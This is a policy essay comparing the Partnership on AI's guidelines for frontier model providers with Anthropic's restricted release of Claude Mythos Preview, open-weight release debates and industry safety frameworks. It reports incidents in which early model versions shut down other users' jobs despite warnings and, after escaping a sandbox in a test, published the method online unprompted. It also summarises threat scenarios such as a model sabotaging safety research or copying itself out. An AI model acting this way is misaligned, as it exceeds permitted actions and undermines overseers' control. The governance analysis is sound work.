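That would still leave out the small company with a dangerous model, which was Newsom's original concern. In November 2026, his administration recommended broader rules: baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Universal standards would make it less important whether a model is above or below 10²⁶. They would also apply to the smaller companies behind the frontier, which the legislature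 said it wanted to avoid burdening when it passed SB 53.

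## What the Partnership on AI asks of frontier model providers

The Partnership on AI has 22 guidelines for providers of frontier models in restricted release: five for research and development, six for the period before release, four for the period after it, and seven on workers and society. Nearly all include baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum for meeting the guideline, and recommended practices, which go further.

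Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how the guidelines apply in practice. Anthropic decided against general release, largely because of the model's hacking skills. In April 2026 it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, these participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They can use the model through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

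Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model in more than 240 pages. A system card is a developer's report on a finished model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic was following its own safety policy, so any match between its conduct and the Partnership's guidelines doesn't show that the guidelines influenced it.

### Research and development

The Partnership on AI asks the provider to begin by looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. At minimum, the provider should regularly run experiments to detect early signs of these risks, such as unusual skill at persuasion, and estimate how likely and how serious the risks are. The Partnership recommends doing this together with governments, academics and rival companies.

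The provider should also develop the model in steps, which the Partnership calls "responsible iteration". As a baseline, the provider should forecast the model's abilities before development, start small, test for risks along the way and correct the forecasts. It should then try the model in a limited setting before considering a full release. The Partnership also recommends keeping a record of each round and asking experts and affected users for feedback.

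Anthropic did much of this with Mythos. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company restricted a new model to a small group for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. Wide internal use began on February 24, and the partners received access six weeks later. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was extending access to about 150 more organizations.

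The 24-hour review did not reveal how much trouble the model could cause. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to all users despite specific warnings to be careful. In a safety test, an early version broke out of a sealed-off computer, as instructed, but then published details of its method on several obscure websites without being asked. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it began using them. Its automated tests had not adequately reproduced the long sessions on networked computers in which such problems arose.

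For baseline security, the Partnership asks providers to protect the model from the start of development, hire people to try to break in, check whether anyone could tamper with the training data, and fix weaknesses before release. It also recommends paying outsiders who report flaws and sharing lessons across the industry. Anthropic describes controls against theft of the model weights, but outsiders can't judge how well they work.

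The provider also needs an oversight structure, such as an independent safety board or an ethics review, that sets rules for release, including when not to release a model. The Partnership recommends telling the public how this structure works. Anthropic has such a structure, with a published policy and a Responsible Scaling Officer who makes the final determination on risk. But Anthropic says the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos from the general public, so its most important decision about the model went beyond its written rules.

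#### The pre-systems card

The Partnership on AI asks providers to write a "pre-systems card" before research on a model begins. The card describes the planned approach to training data, the planned tests and safety evaluations, and the development team. The baseline practices are to write the card, submit it to regulators where the law requires this, and update it when plans change. The Partnership also recommends having independent experts review the card. It summarizes the guideline as disclosing the plans, but none of the practices specifies publication, so a provider could arguably meet the baseline without making the card public.

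Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues for this kind of advance notice and proposes making it more detailed. A company would share the expected training dates, the compute, where the computers are, the abilities it expects the model to have and how many weeks outside testers will have.

Testers could then reserve time, and governments could prepare for what the model might do. Outsiders could also check the figures against one another, since compute, data, training time and ability are related. If a company planned to use ten times as much compute as it had before but forecast no new abilities, a regulator could ask why. There would also be a record if the company promised outside testers eight weeks but gave them one.

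Belfield expects companies to object to the paperwork, but argues convincingly that they already hold the information and that writing it down costs little compared with training a frontier model. A company could avoid helping attackers by telling the public only that its security is adequate and giving its government the details. Belfield has no firm answer to the worry that rivals would learn a company's costs and launch dates, and suggests only weighing the commercial harm of disclosing each item against the public benefit.

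Anthropic published the system card and a separate risk report for Mythos six weeks after it began using the model internally, so neither is a pre-systems card. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a public plan for assessing risk, but it covers Anthropic's models in general, and the company did not adopt the version it used for Mythos until February 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic also wrote a private plan for this model or gave one to a government.

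#### The safety case

The Partnership also recommends a written "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop, but does not specify a format. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, information security and planned tests. Operators of nuclear power plants have to produce similar documents. Under the paper's proposal, companies might eventually have to satisfy a regulator with a safety case before training a frontier model.

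A developer might claim that training its next model won't seriously endanger the public. It could support this with three narrower claims: the model probably won't be able to help anyone make a dangerous virus, tests during training would reveal the ability if it appeared, and nobody could steal the weights in the meantime. The evidence might be results from smaller models, a testing schedule and a report from hired hackers. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can then point to the claim that fails. This method is harder to apply to a model than to a power plant, because the developer can only forecast the model's abilities and, as Belfield notes, training can bring surprises.

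Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report on Mythos, is the nearest equivalent. It covers the danger of the model acting against the company's wishes. For that to cause harm, the model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic uses the model's behavior in training and tests to estimate the chance of an attempt, and its own monitoring and security to estimate the chance of success. It then applies both estimates to six scenarios, such as the model sabotaging safety research or copying itself outside the company.

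Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admits errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable with a more capable model. The report is a serious safety argument, but Anthropic published it only at release, while the Partnership wants one before development. Anthropic also removed some passages from the public version and promised to show them to some outside reviewers.

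### Before release

The Partnership on AI asks providers to run their own evaluations, covering at least fairness, harmful outputs, new risks and foreseeable misuse. People from several disciplines should carry them out, and the provider should document the results and act on them. Anthropic's tests of Mythos ranged from biological weapons to political bias, which fits the guideline well.

Under the Partnership on AI's baseline, providers should consult independent auditors and give outside evaluators enough access, computing resources and time to do their work before release. The Partnership also recommends adding panels and focus groups. METR, Epoch AI and government organizations tested Mythos, but in one outside test of its ability to do AI research, the model was "severely time constrained", according to Anthropic. It rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished project,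 and lack of time was one reason it missed the fifth. Anthropic therefore treats the result as a lower bound. On this test at least, the company fell short of the baseline. A pre-systems card with the planned testing time could have shown whether Anthropic had intended it to be so short.

Red teaming should continue throughout development. The baseline calls for staff and independent experts who have good reason to find flaws, and for responsible disclosure of what they find. Anthropic used outside experts, including two specialists in defense against chemical weapons, and published summaries of their findings.

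The provider should then publish a "key ingredient list", along with its test methods, results and limitations. The list "can include" the model's compute, number of parameters, architecture and approach to training data, and the provider may leave out anything dangerous to share. Anthropic reports test results at length, but its section on training describes the data only in general terms and doesn't give the compute or number of parameters. This is hard to call a breach because the wording is "can include", but outsiders can't tell whether the model is above a legal threshold without the compute figure.

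Developers who build on the model need documentation on suitable uses, limitations and safe practices. Anthropic warned its partners against using Mythos where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. It is unclear what other instructions they received.

The last guideline before release concerns safeguards against misuse. At minimum, providers should build in safety features, publish terms of use, check who their users are, limit how many requests users can send, filter content and regularly retest these controls. The Partnership also recommends that providers make sure users read and understand the terms.

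Anthropic vetted its partners and restricted them to cybersecurity work. It also uses classifiers, programs that flag possible misuse. They look for three kinds of request, ranging from almost always malicious, such as writing a computer worm, to often legitimate, such as searching for flaws. In this release they do not block cybersecurity requests, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. Anthropic does apply real-time controls to chemical and biological weapons requests.

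This is a reasonable exception to the advice on filtering, since the identity checks keep most attackers out. The remaining danger is a rogue employee at one of the partners or a stolen password, in which case Anthropic would depend on noticing the misuse quickly.

### After release

The Partnership on AI asks the provider to keep monitoring the model for poor performance, unfairness, misuse and risks from combining it with other models, and to have a procedure for responding to problems. It also recommends studying the model's real-world effects, perhaps with outside researchers.

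As a baseline, the Partnership asks providers to give outsiders and staff a secure way to report incidents, and to notify regulators and partners of critical ones "according to established criteria", which it does not supply. It also recommends that providers contribute anonymized data to shared databases so that the industry can spot patterns.

The Partnership on AI's guideline on transparency reports is weaker than its title suggests. A provider meets the baseline by helping to develop common standards for such reports. Publishing regular figures on usage and violations is only a recommended practice.

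Finally, the provider needs criteria for restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending all use until it fixes a problem, or retiring the model permanently. The Partnership recommends continuing to monitor a retired model, since someone could still steal its weights.

Anthropic's account of the incidents inside the company is unusually frank. But it wrote the system card and risk report for the day of release, so they cannot show how well it has monitored its partners since. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, went offline for a time. The company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that it restored access for a set of US organizations after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval. The episode shows that a provider can cut off a restricted model after release, but little about Anthropic's own criteria for doing so.

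### Workers and society

The checklist's most concrete practices protect workers, often hired through contractors, who label training data or check a model's outputs. At minimum, the Partnership on AI wants the provider or its contractor to pay them more than the local living wage, give them instructions tested for clarity, let them refuse tasks, and offer a simple way to report problems. It also recommends a pilot before each project, surveys of all workers, and disclosure of new kinds of labor, such as red teaming. Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards. It gives no wage figures, so outsiders can't check whether the pay exceeds a living wage.

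The other six guidelines on society apply to a wider range of people:

| Subject | Baseline | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Be open enough about models and data for academics and campaign groups to audit them; help develop audit methods | None listed |
| Human rights | Assess effects before release, especially on vulnerable groups | Publish the risks, methods and remedies |
| Feedback | Give developers and users a way to comment | Ask people whom the model affects indirectly |
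| Environment | Measure and report energy use and emissions | Take them into account in development |
| Synthetic content | Provide visible labels and hidden markers; assess how robust they are | Develop tools to identify synthetic voice and text |
| Jobs | Decide which risks are severe enough to disclose; assess them and share the findings | Work with others, including worker organizations, to measure and reduce them |

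On the environment and jobs, the baseline mostly covers measurement and disclosure, so a provider could meet it without using less energy or protecting any jobs.

Anthropic's system card matches this part of the guidance least. Its table of contents lists no section on energy use, human rights or jobs. Anthropic may cover these subjects elsewhere, but the card doesn't include the amount of electricity used to train Mythos. It does contain a long assessment of the model's welfare, a subject the Partnership does not raise.

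### Models used only inside a company

The Partnership on AI applies only eight of the 22 guidelines in its downloadable checklist to a frontier model in closed development: looking for new risks, developing in steps, security, oversight, internal evaluation, red teaming, fair treatment of data workers and environmental reporting. It drops the guidelines on the pre-systems card, outside evaluation, public reporting and everything after release.

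The website's version of the list differs from the checklist. The Partnership on AI put the text on pre-systems cards under the website's security heading, apparently by mistake, so a provider using the website would write a card but find no security practices. The checklist includes the security practices but leaves out the card. It also makes independent red teaming part of the baseline, while the website only recommends it.

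Some omissions make sense, since a company that keeps a model to itself has no outside developers to write documentation for. The omission of monitoring is harder to understand, especially since "closed" can also mean that the model is built into the company's own products. In November 2024, the Partnership on AI said this arrangement might become increasingly common, yet a company that chose it would have no guideline on monitoring or incident reporting.

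Monitoring matters even when only staff use the model. The incidents in internal use of Mythos occurred before April 7, while the model was in closed development. Anthropic monitored that use and later described the incidents publicly, which is more than the Partnership asks of a closed model's provider.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures that would fill this gap. Developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. The paper recommends that they disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Because disclosure carries risks, some of this information could go into public system cards and some into confidential reports to regulators.

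### How the demands grow

The number of guidelines depends on both the model and the release. Below the first two rows, the table describes restricted release:

| | Specialized | Advanced | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for restricted release | 11 | 19 | 22 |
| Guidelines for closed development | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Planning before development | No specific guideline | No specific guideline | Forecast of abilities and pre-systems card |
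| Outside evaluation | No specific guideline | Controlled access for researchers | Also enough computing resources and time |
| Monitoring | Light, and only recommended | Continuous | Also covers risks from combining models |
| Effects on jobs | No specific guideline | No specific guideline | Assess and disclose severe risks |

The number of guidelines increases most between specialized and advanced models. Moving from an advanced model to a frontier model in restricted release adds only three, on development in steps, pre-systems cards and jobs, though several others are worded more strictly. A provider that wrongly classifies a frontier model as advanced would therefore still find most of the relevant advice.

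The demands don't always rise with capability. Openness to outside inspection is a baseline practice for specialized and frontier models but only a recommended one for advanced models. The Partnership on AI doesn't explain this, and it may be an oversight.

### Broad coverage without a pass mark

The main strength of the Partnership's guidance is its breadth. It covers the few severe risks that company safety frameworks mainly deal with, as well as bias, pay and carbon emissions, and it applies to a model from initial planning to retirement.

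In 2023 the Partnership on AI published a chart of sixteen risks, from hallucination to automated surveillance. It omits the risk of a model acting against its operators' wishes, as early versions of Mythos did. The Partnership acknowledges that the chart is incomplete, and a provider that looked for new risks might find this one, but anybody revising the guidance now would surely add it.

The guidance also sets no threshold at which a test result should stop a release. Providers should "address identified risks and adapt deployment plans accordingly". If a provider found that its model helps novices complete twice as many steps toward making a virus, it could withhold the model, add a filter or put a warning in the user manual, and claim in each case to have followed the guideline.

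One reason not to set pass marks is that tests quickly become obsolete. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a test from 2024, and Mythos solved each one in all ten attempts. The company no longer finds Cybench informative about leading models, so a pass mark based on it would already need replacing.

A numerical threshold can also leave a lot to judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company found that its models' recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the data. It still concluded that Mythos was below the threshold, partly because the staff involved attributed the gains to human research. Anthropic concedes that it can't publish the details behind this evidence, though outside reviewers have seen more of them.

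These are good reasons for the Partnership not to choose one number for all providers. But it could ask each provider to state in its pre-systems card which results would make it delay or withhold the model. The provider would still choose the tests, and could replace outdated ones if it explained why. Outsiders with access to the card could then compare the provider's decision with what it had said it would do.

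### The case for leaving practice open

The Partnership on AI admits that some of its advice is unfinished. It calls robust outside auditing "an open challenge", says baseline practices for disclosure and incident reporting are still emerging, and notes that developing models in steps is a less-explored safeguard. It offers the guidelines as a framework for further research rather than complete instructions.

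There is a reasonable case for this restraint. If the Partnership had fixed a standard audit in 2023, providers might have kept using it after better methods appeared. Giving every auditor two weeks, for example, could allow too little time to test research ability and more than a simple check needs. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* similarly argues that any proposed law should be flexible because companies' safety frameworks are still evolving. Anthropic would benefit from lenient rules, but its trouble with outdated tests supports the argument.

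The argument is weaker for disclosure. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting requirements should probably be quite specific, because it is relatively clear what governments need to know and developers already publish model cards (short, standard descriptions of their models). Providers have compute and parameter counts in their records. The Partnership could replace "can include" with "includes" and keep the exception for dangerous information.

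Audits and incident reports are harder to standardize, since people still disagree about how much access an auditor needs and which incidents are critical. Leaving those questions open was sensible in 2023, but the guidelines apparently haven't been updated since November 2024, so they don't include what developers and auditors have learned since.

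## Open models and the companies that build on them

Anthropic kept control of Mythos Preview's weights, so it could vet users, watch for misuse and cut off access. A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers, and users can train away the model's refusals. If the provider later finds a serious flaw, it can release a better version but can't recall the old one.

For open releases, the Partnership on AI therefore replaces several of the practices it asks of providers that keep control of their models:

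| Purpose | Restricted release of a frontier model | Open release of an advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out bad actors | Check users' identity and limit their requests | Publish a license that prohibits harmful uses |
| Block harmful answers | Filter content and keep retesting the filters | Build in safety features that users can't easily remove |
| Notice misuse | Monitor the deployed model continuously | Follow public feedback in forums and on sites such as GitHub |
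| Withdraw the model | Restrict, suspend or retire it | Stop hosting it or change its license |

The replacements are weaker. A license deters only people who fear a lawsuit, and usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce it. The Partnership on AI adds that restrictive licenses conflict with open-source norms and may push developers toward less restricted models, leaving the safest ones with fewer users. Monitoring public forums reveals only what users choose to discuss, which is unlikely to include fraud. Safety features that survive tampering are the hardest to provide, and in 2024 the Partnership described research on them as fairly early. One idea was a "self-destructing" model that breaks when somebody tries to remove its safeguards.

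Testing before release matters more for open models because providers can do less about them afterward. Checking whether extra training can undo the safeguards is a baseline practice for open advanced models. The Partnership also passes on a suggestion that open models should, for the same reason, meet a higher standard than closed ones.

### The advice on open frontier models

The Partnership on AI's website covers the open release of frontier models in two short paragraphs, not a list of guidelines. It recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" to gain confidence in managing the risks before they consider open release, because such models may have unprecedented abilities that nobody has tested enough in use. It says open access "may become viable" later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated."

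This advice has not changed. The Partnership on AI summarized it in the same terms in October 2023. The Partnership on AI (2024) quoted the full 2023 wording in its comments to a US government agency, and that wording was still on the website in July 2026.

The Partnership on AI, however, described the advice more narrowly in its July 2024 report on open models. It mentioned only models that are better than current AI at teaching themselves or that act directly in the real world, and left out those that qualify as frontier by their general ability or scale. By that version, a provider should hold back an open agent with modest abilities but could immediately publish a far more capable model that only writes text. The website's version makes more sense because it covers every frontier model.

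The Partnership supports open release in general. It told the US agency that governments should single out open models for restrictions only if they pose a greater risk than closed models, or a different one. It said such a risk might arise, especially with frontier models, because nobody can reverse an open release and use is hard to monitor afterward.

### The April 2024 workshop

The 2023 guidance was addressed only to model providers, who can do little once a model is public. The workshop with GitHub on April 11, 2024, was meant to find out who else could act and how to reduce harm without making open models less accessible. It opened with remarks by an official from the US agency that had recently collected public comments on open models.

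The Partnership on AI cited Stanford AI Index figures showing that 66% of the 149 foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from 33% in 2021. It said researchers had not yet found that open models significantly increased safety risks overall, but thought these models might make it easier to produce sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.

The Partnership on AI thanks participants and reviewers from Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Stanford and the American Civil Liberties Union, among others. It names nobody from Meta or Google, although it uses their Llama and Gemma models as examples. The list is incomplete, but these companies' views would have mattered because they decide whether to publish their models' weights.

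The July report that followed contains 15 safeguards: ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. The Partnership calls the division of labor an "initial" consensus and says several assignments need more thought. It also distinguishes reckless use from deliberate misuse. Better instructions may help a reckless developer, but a criminal will ignore them, so society also needs defenses outside AI, such as security checks at biology laboratories.

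The report also suggests two compromises between open and closed release. A provider could start with trusted partners, then extend access to researchers, and publish the weights only if each stage goes well. Or it could publish other components, such as the training data or safety tests, and keep the weights private. The Partnership concedes that people still disagree about which models need a staged release.

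According to GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), policymakers often understand companies that control a whole product better than they understand scattered open projects. GitHub hosts many such projects, so it has a stake in how governments treat them, but a map of who does what is useful whatever one thinks of open release.

### Who can do what

In November 2024, the Partnership on AI turned the 15 safeguards into its checklist for open releases of advanced models. It divides most of the work among four roles:

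| Role | What it does | What it can see and control | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Everything before release; afterward, mostly public discussion and reports | Filtered training data, testing, license, built-in safety features, instructions for developers |
| Adapter | Fine-tunes the model for a purpose, such as medicine, or for particular hardware | Its own changes, but little of the later use | Safety measures for that purpose |
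| Hosting service | Offers models for download, runs them for customers, or both | Who uploads a model; how people use it only if the service runs it | Rules for hosted models, removal of models, penalties for users |
| Application developer | Builds the model into a product | What users ask and what the product answers | Filters, labels on AI-generated content, monitoring, suspension of users |

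A company can have several roles. Hugging Face, for example, both distributes models and runs them. When it runs one, it can monitor requests much as the provider of a closed model does. When it offers a download, it can remove the model from its site or make it harder to find, but it can't see what people do with their copies. Penalties depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than against those who download them.

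The Partnership also suggests that hosts could review a model's documentation and testing before accepting it. This would catch some bad models early but slow developers who publish frequent revisions. It might also make the host a publisher instead of a neutral platform, which the Partnership says would raise further concerns.

Providers are among those primarily responsible for 12 of the 15 safeguards, application developers for six, hosts for five and adapters for one. Adapters have a secondary role in seven others. It is strange to give adapters so little primary responsibility, because safeguards are most likely to disappear during fine-tuning. The Partnership acknowledged in July 2024 that adapters might deserve closer attention as their part of the industry matured. The checklist also omits hosts from the companies responsible for monitoring, which looks like a mistake because its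 text says that companies running models should monitor them directly.

### A worked example: the persuasive assistant

Suppose a provider publishes the weights of a chat model that refuses to write scam messages. Another company, the adapter, fine-tunes the model on thousands of sales calls to make it more persuasive. This also weakens the model's refusals, but the adapter doesn't notice. A hosting service runs the new model for paying customers, and one of them builds an application that sends people messages pretending to come from their bank.

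The provider had its best chance to act before release. It could have fine-tuned its own model on similar data and discovered that the refusals didn't last. It could then have strengthened them, warned companies adapting the model to retest it, or supplied a separate filter, as Meta does with Llama Guard. After release, it could only respond to reports and perhaps sue over the license.

The company that adapted the model could have repeated the provider's safety tests after fine-tuning and restored the refusals with more training. Because the company was reckless rather than malicious, clear instructions might have been enough to get it to do so. European law would be unlikely to treat the company as the new model's provider, since ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold of a third of the original training compute.

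The host was the last company in the chain with both the means and a reason to stop the fraud. Because it ran the model, it could have noticed one customer generating thousands of messages in a bank's name, closed the account, and told the adapter what had gone wrong. To notice this, it would have had to read or scan customers' requests, which would have reduced their privacy.

The application developer could have stopped the fraud at any time, but it was the one committing it. The safeguards that the Partnership assigns to application developers work against dishonest users only if the developer is honest.

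If the fraudster had downloaded the model and run it on their own computers, the host would have seen only a download. Nobody in the chain could have detected the messages, and stopping them would have been up to phone companies, banks and the police. The Partnership's own example, sexual images made without consent, also involves social media platforms, which can limit how far the images spread.

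### The dispute over open frontier models

The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. On May 29, 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on October 16, 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, while older open models were six to ten months behind. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum post, found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones, whose questions developers can train on.

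A model four months behind the leading models would probably count as frontier under the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month test. Under the Partnership on AI's description, it would be only "advanced", unless its ability to act as an agent makes it frontier. The Partnership's advice to delay open release of frontier models may therefore not apply to the models people are arguing about.

#### The case for open release

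Supporters argue that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competing models that customers can run and alter themselves. Microsoft's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

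The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, so restrictions on open models could have hurt them without protecting any product of their own. OpenAI, which does sell such access, signed later. Its signature is better evidence than theirs that the argument appeals to companies that don't depend on open models.

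Openness also lets anyone test a model for as long as they like without its developer's permission, whereas outside testers of Mythos Preview ran short of time. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2 would help users develop working cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But if testers get a model only after its release, their findings come too late to prevent it from being released.

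The third argument is that defenders need good tools too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A defender can run an open model on its own network without sending sensitive data to another company or waiting for that company to grant it access.

#### The case against

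Critics reply that attackers get the same tools and no one can take them back. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, adds that attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

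Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. In an experiment that Epoch AI published on October 29, 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The victim had to click only once. A closed model might have been able to do the same, but its provider could have noticed and closed the account.

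Anthropic, one of the critics, sells closed models, so it too has a commercial interest. Its position is milder than some of its opponents suggest. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has never advocated banning them and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

#### Where the arguments leave a provider

Competition is a strong reason to publish most open models, but it doesn't justify publishing one that can do serious damage. The argument that open weights help defenders is weaker at the frontier than it looks, because defenders can get much of the benefit without the weights. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws under restricted access. But only organizations Anthropic chose got that access, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among them.

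Even a temporary delay is valuable, because if open models follow closed ones by six months, defenders have about six months to repair the flaws that closed models find. American restrictions alone can't guarantee that time, because most of the capable open models are Chinese. Instead of restrictions, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open models of its own. That would give honest developers a better option, though attackers could still use the Chinese models. Webster notes that China's government has endorsed both openness and control but has not settled how to balance them.

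The Partnership on AI's advice to start with restricted access fits this evidence, but it doesn't specify when a provider may lift the restrictions. "Adequate safeguards" is a poor test for a model whose safeguards users can remove. A better test would be whether skilled testers who remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harm can make it do anything seriously dangerous that people couldn't already do without it. In July 2024, the Partnership acknowledged that nobody had yet set out the level of risk at which a provider should keep its weights private.

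## How industry and government frameworks compare

The Partnership on AI leaves providers to decide when a test result is bad enough to stop a release. Under most other frameworks, developers have to decide this in advance by setting thresholds for severe risks. They then test the model against those thresholds and, if it crosses one, add safeguards or hold the model back. Companies began writing such rules for themselves in 2023, and governments have since put much of this procedure into codes and laws. The frameworks differ more on which models and harms they cover, who does the testing, and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

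### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, contains eight numbered commitments, mostly about the time before release. A signatory promises to:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
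- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
- decide beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.

If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. It also promises to make staff responsible for meeting these commitments, give them enough resources, and tell the public how it is meeting them. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information, but should share them with trusted bodies such as its own government.

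A separate list covers existing good practice, such as red teaming by staff and outsiders, rewards for people who report flaws, and ways for users to recognize AI-generated images and sound. Signatories promise little about the period after release. They assess risks throughout a model's life, but they don't promise to report incidents or have a procedure for retiring a model.

The promise to hold back a model is firmer than anything in the Partnership's guidance, but each company sets its own thresholds. One company might call a model intolerable if novices using it complete twice as many steps toward making a virus, while another might do so only if they complete every step. Both could keep their promise while treating the same model differently. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

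In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

### What the company frameworks have in common

The latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR proposed such policies in 2023, so it isn't neutral, but its comparison is based on long extracts from the companies' own documents.

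#### Choosing the harms

All of the companies except Cohere name biological or chemical weapons as a threat. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Most of the companies name cyberattacks, and half also cover models that could automate AI research, which might make every other danger arrive sooner.

#### Setting the thresholds

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. These thresholds look similar, but companies measure their models against different baselines. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

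Suppose a new model helps novices exactly as much as a chatbot already on sale. The new model can cross OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI's definition uses 2021 as its baseline and the older chatbot did not exist then. It might not cross Meta's threshold, because an attacker could use the older chatbot instead. Meta's approach avoids burdening a company for a danger it didn't create, but if every company reasoned this way, the accepted level of danger could rise with each release.

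#### Testing and safeguards

Nine of the twelve companies specify when they will test, usually before release and sometimes during training. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities when they test it. The other five could comply with their frameworks by running a quick test that understates what the model can do.

The companies promise two main kinds of safeguards. Eleven of the twelve promise to protect model weights from theft, and all twelve promise measures against misuse of a released model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

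#### Deciding on release

Executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough to sell are therefore often also responsible for the company's revenue.

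### If the safeguards are not ready

According to METR, nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and six include both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for release, Magic and Nvidia have them only for development, and Cohere has none. METR made this count before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

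#### Anthropic's rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

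The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. For weapons that a person with basic scientific training could make with a model's help, it promises at least to maintain its existing protections. It promises to delay a model in two situations:

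- Anthropic is clearly ahead, no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Both promises apply only to models that could take over or dramatically speed up AI research, and they may not apply if even one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic would still "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but it doesn't commit to one.

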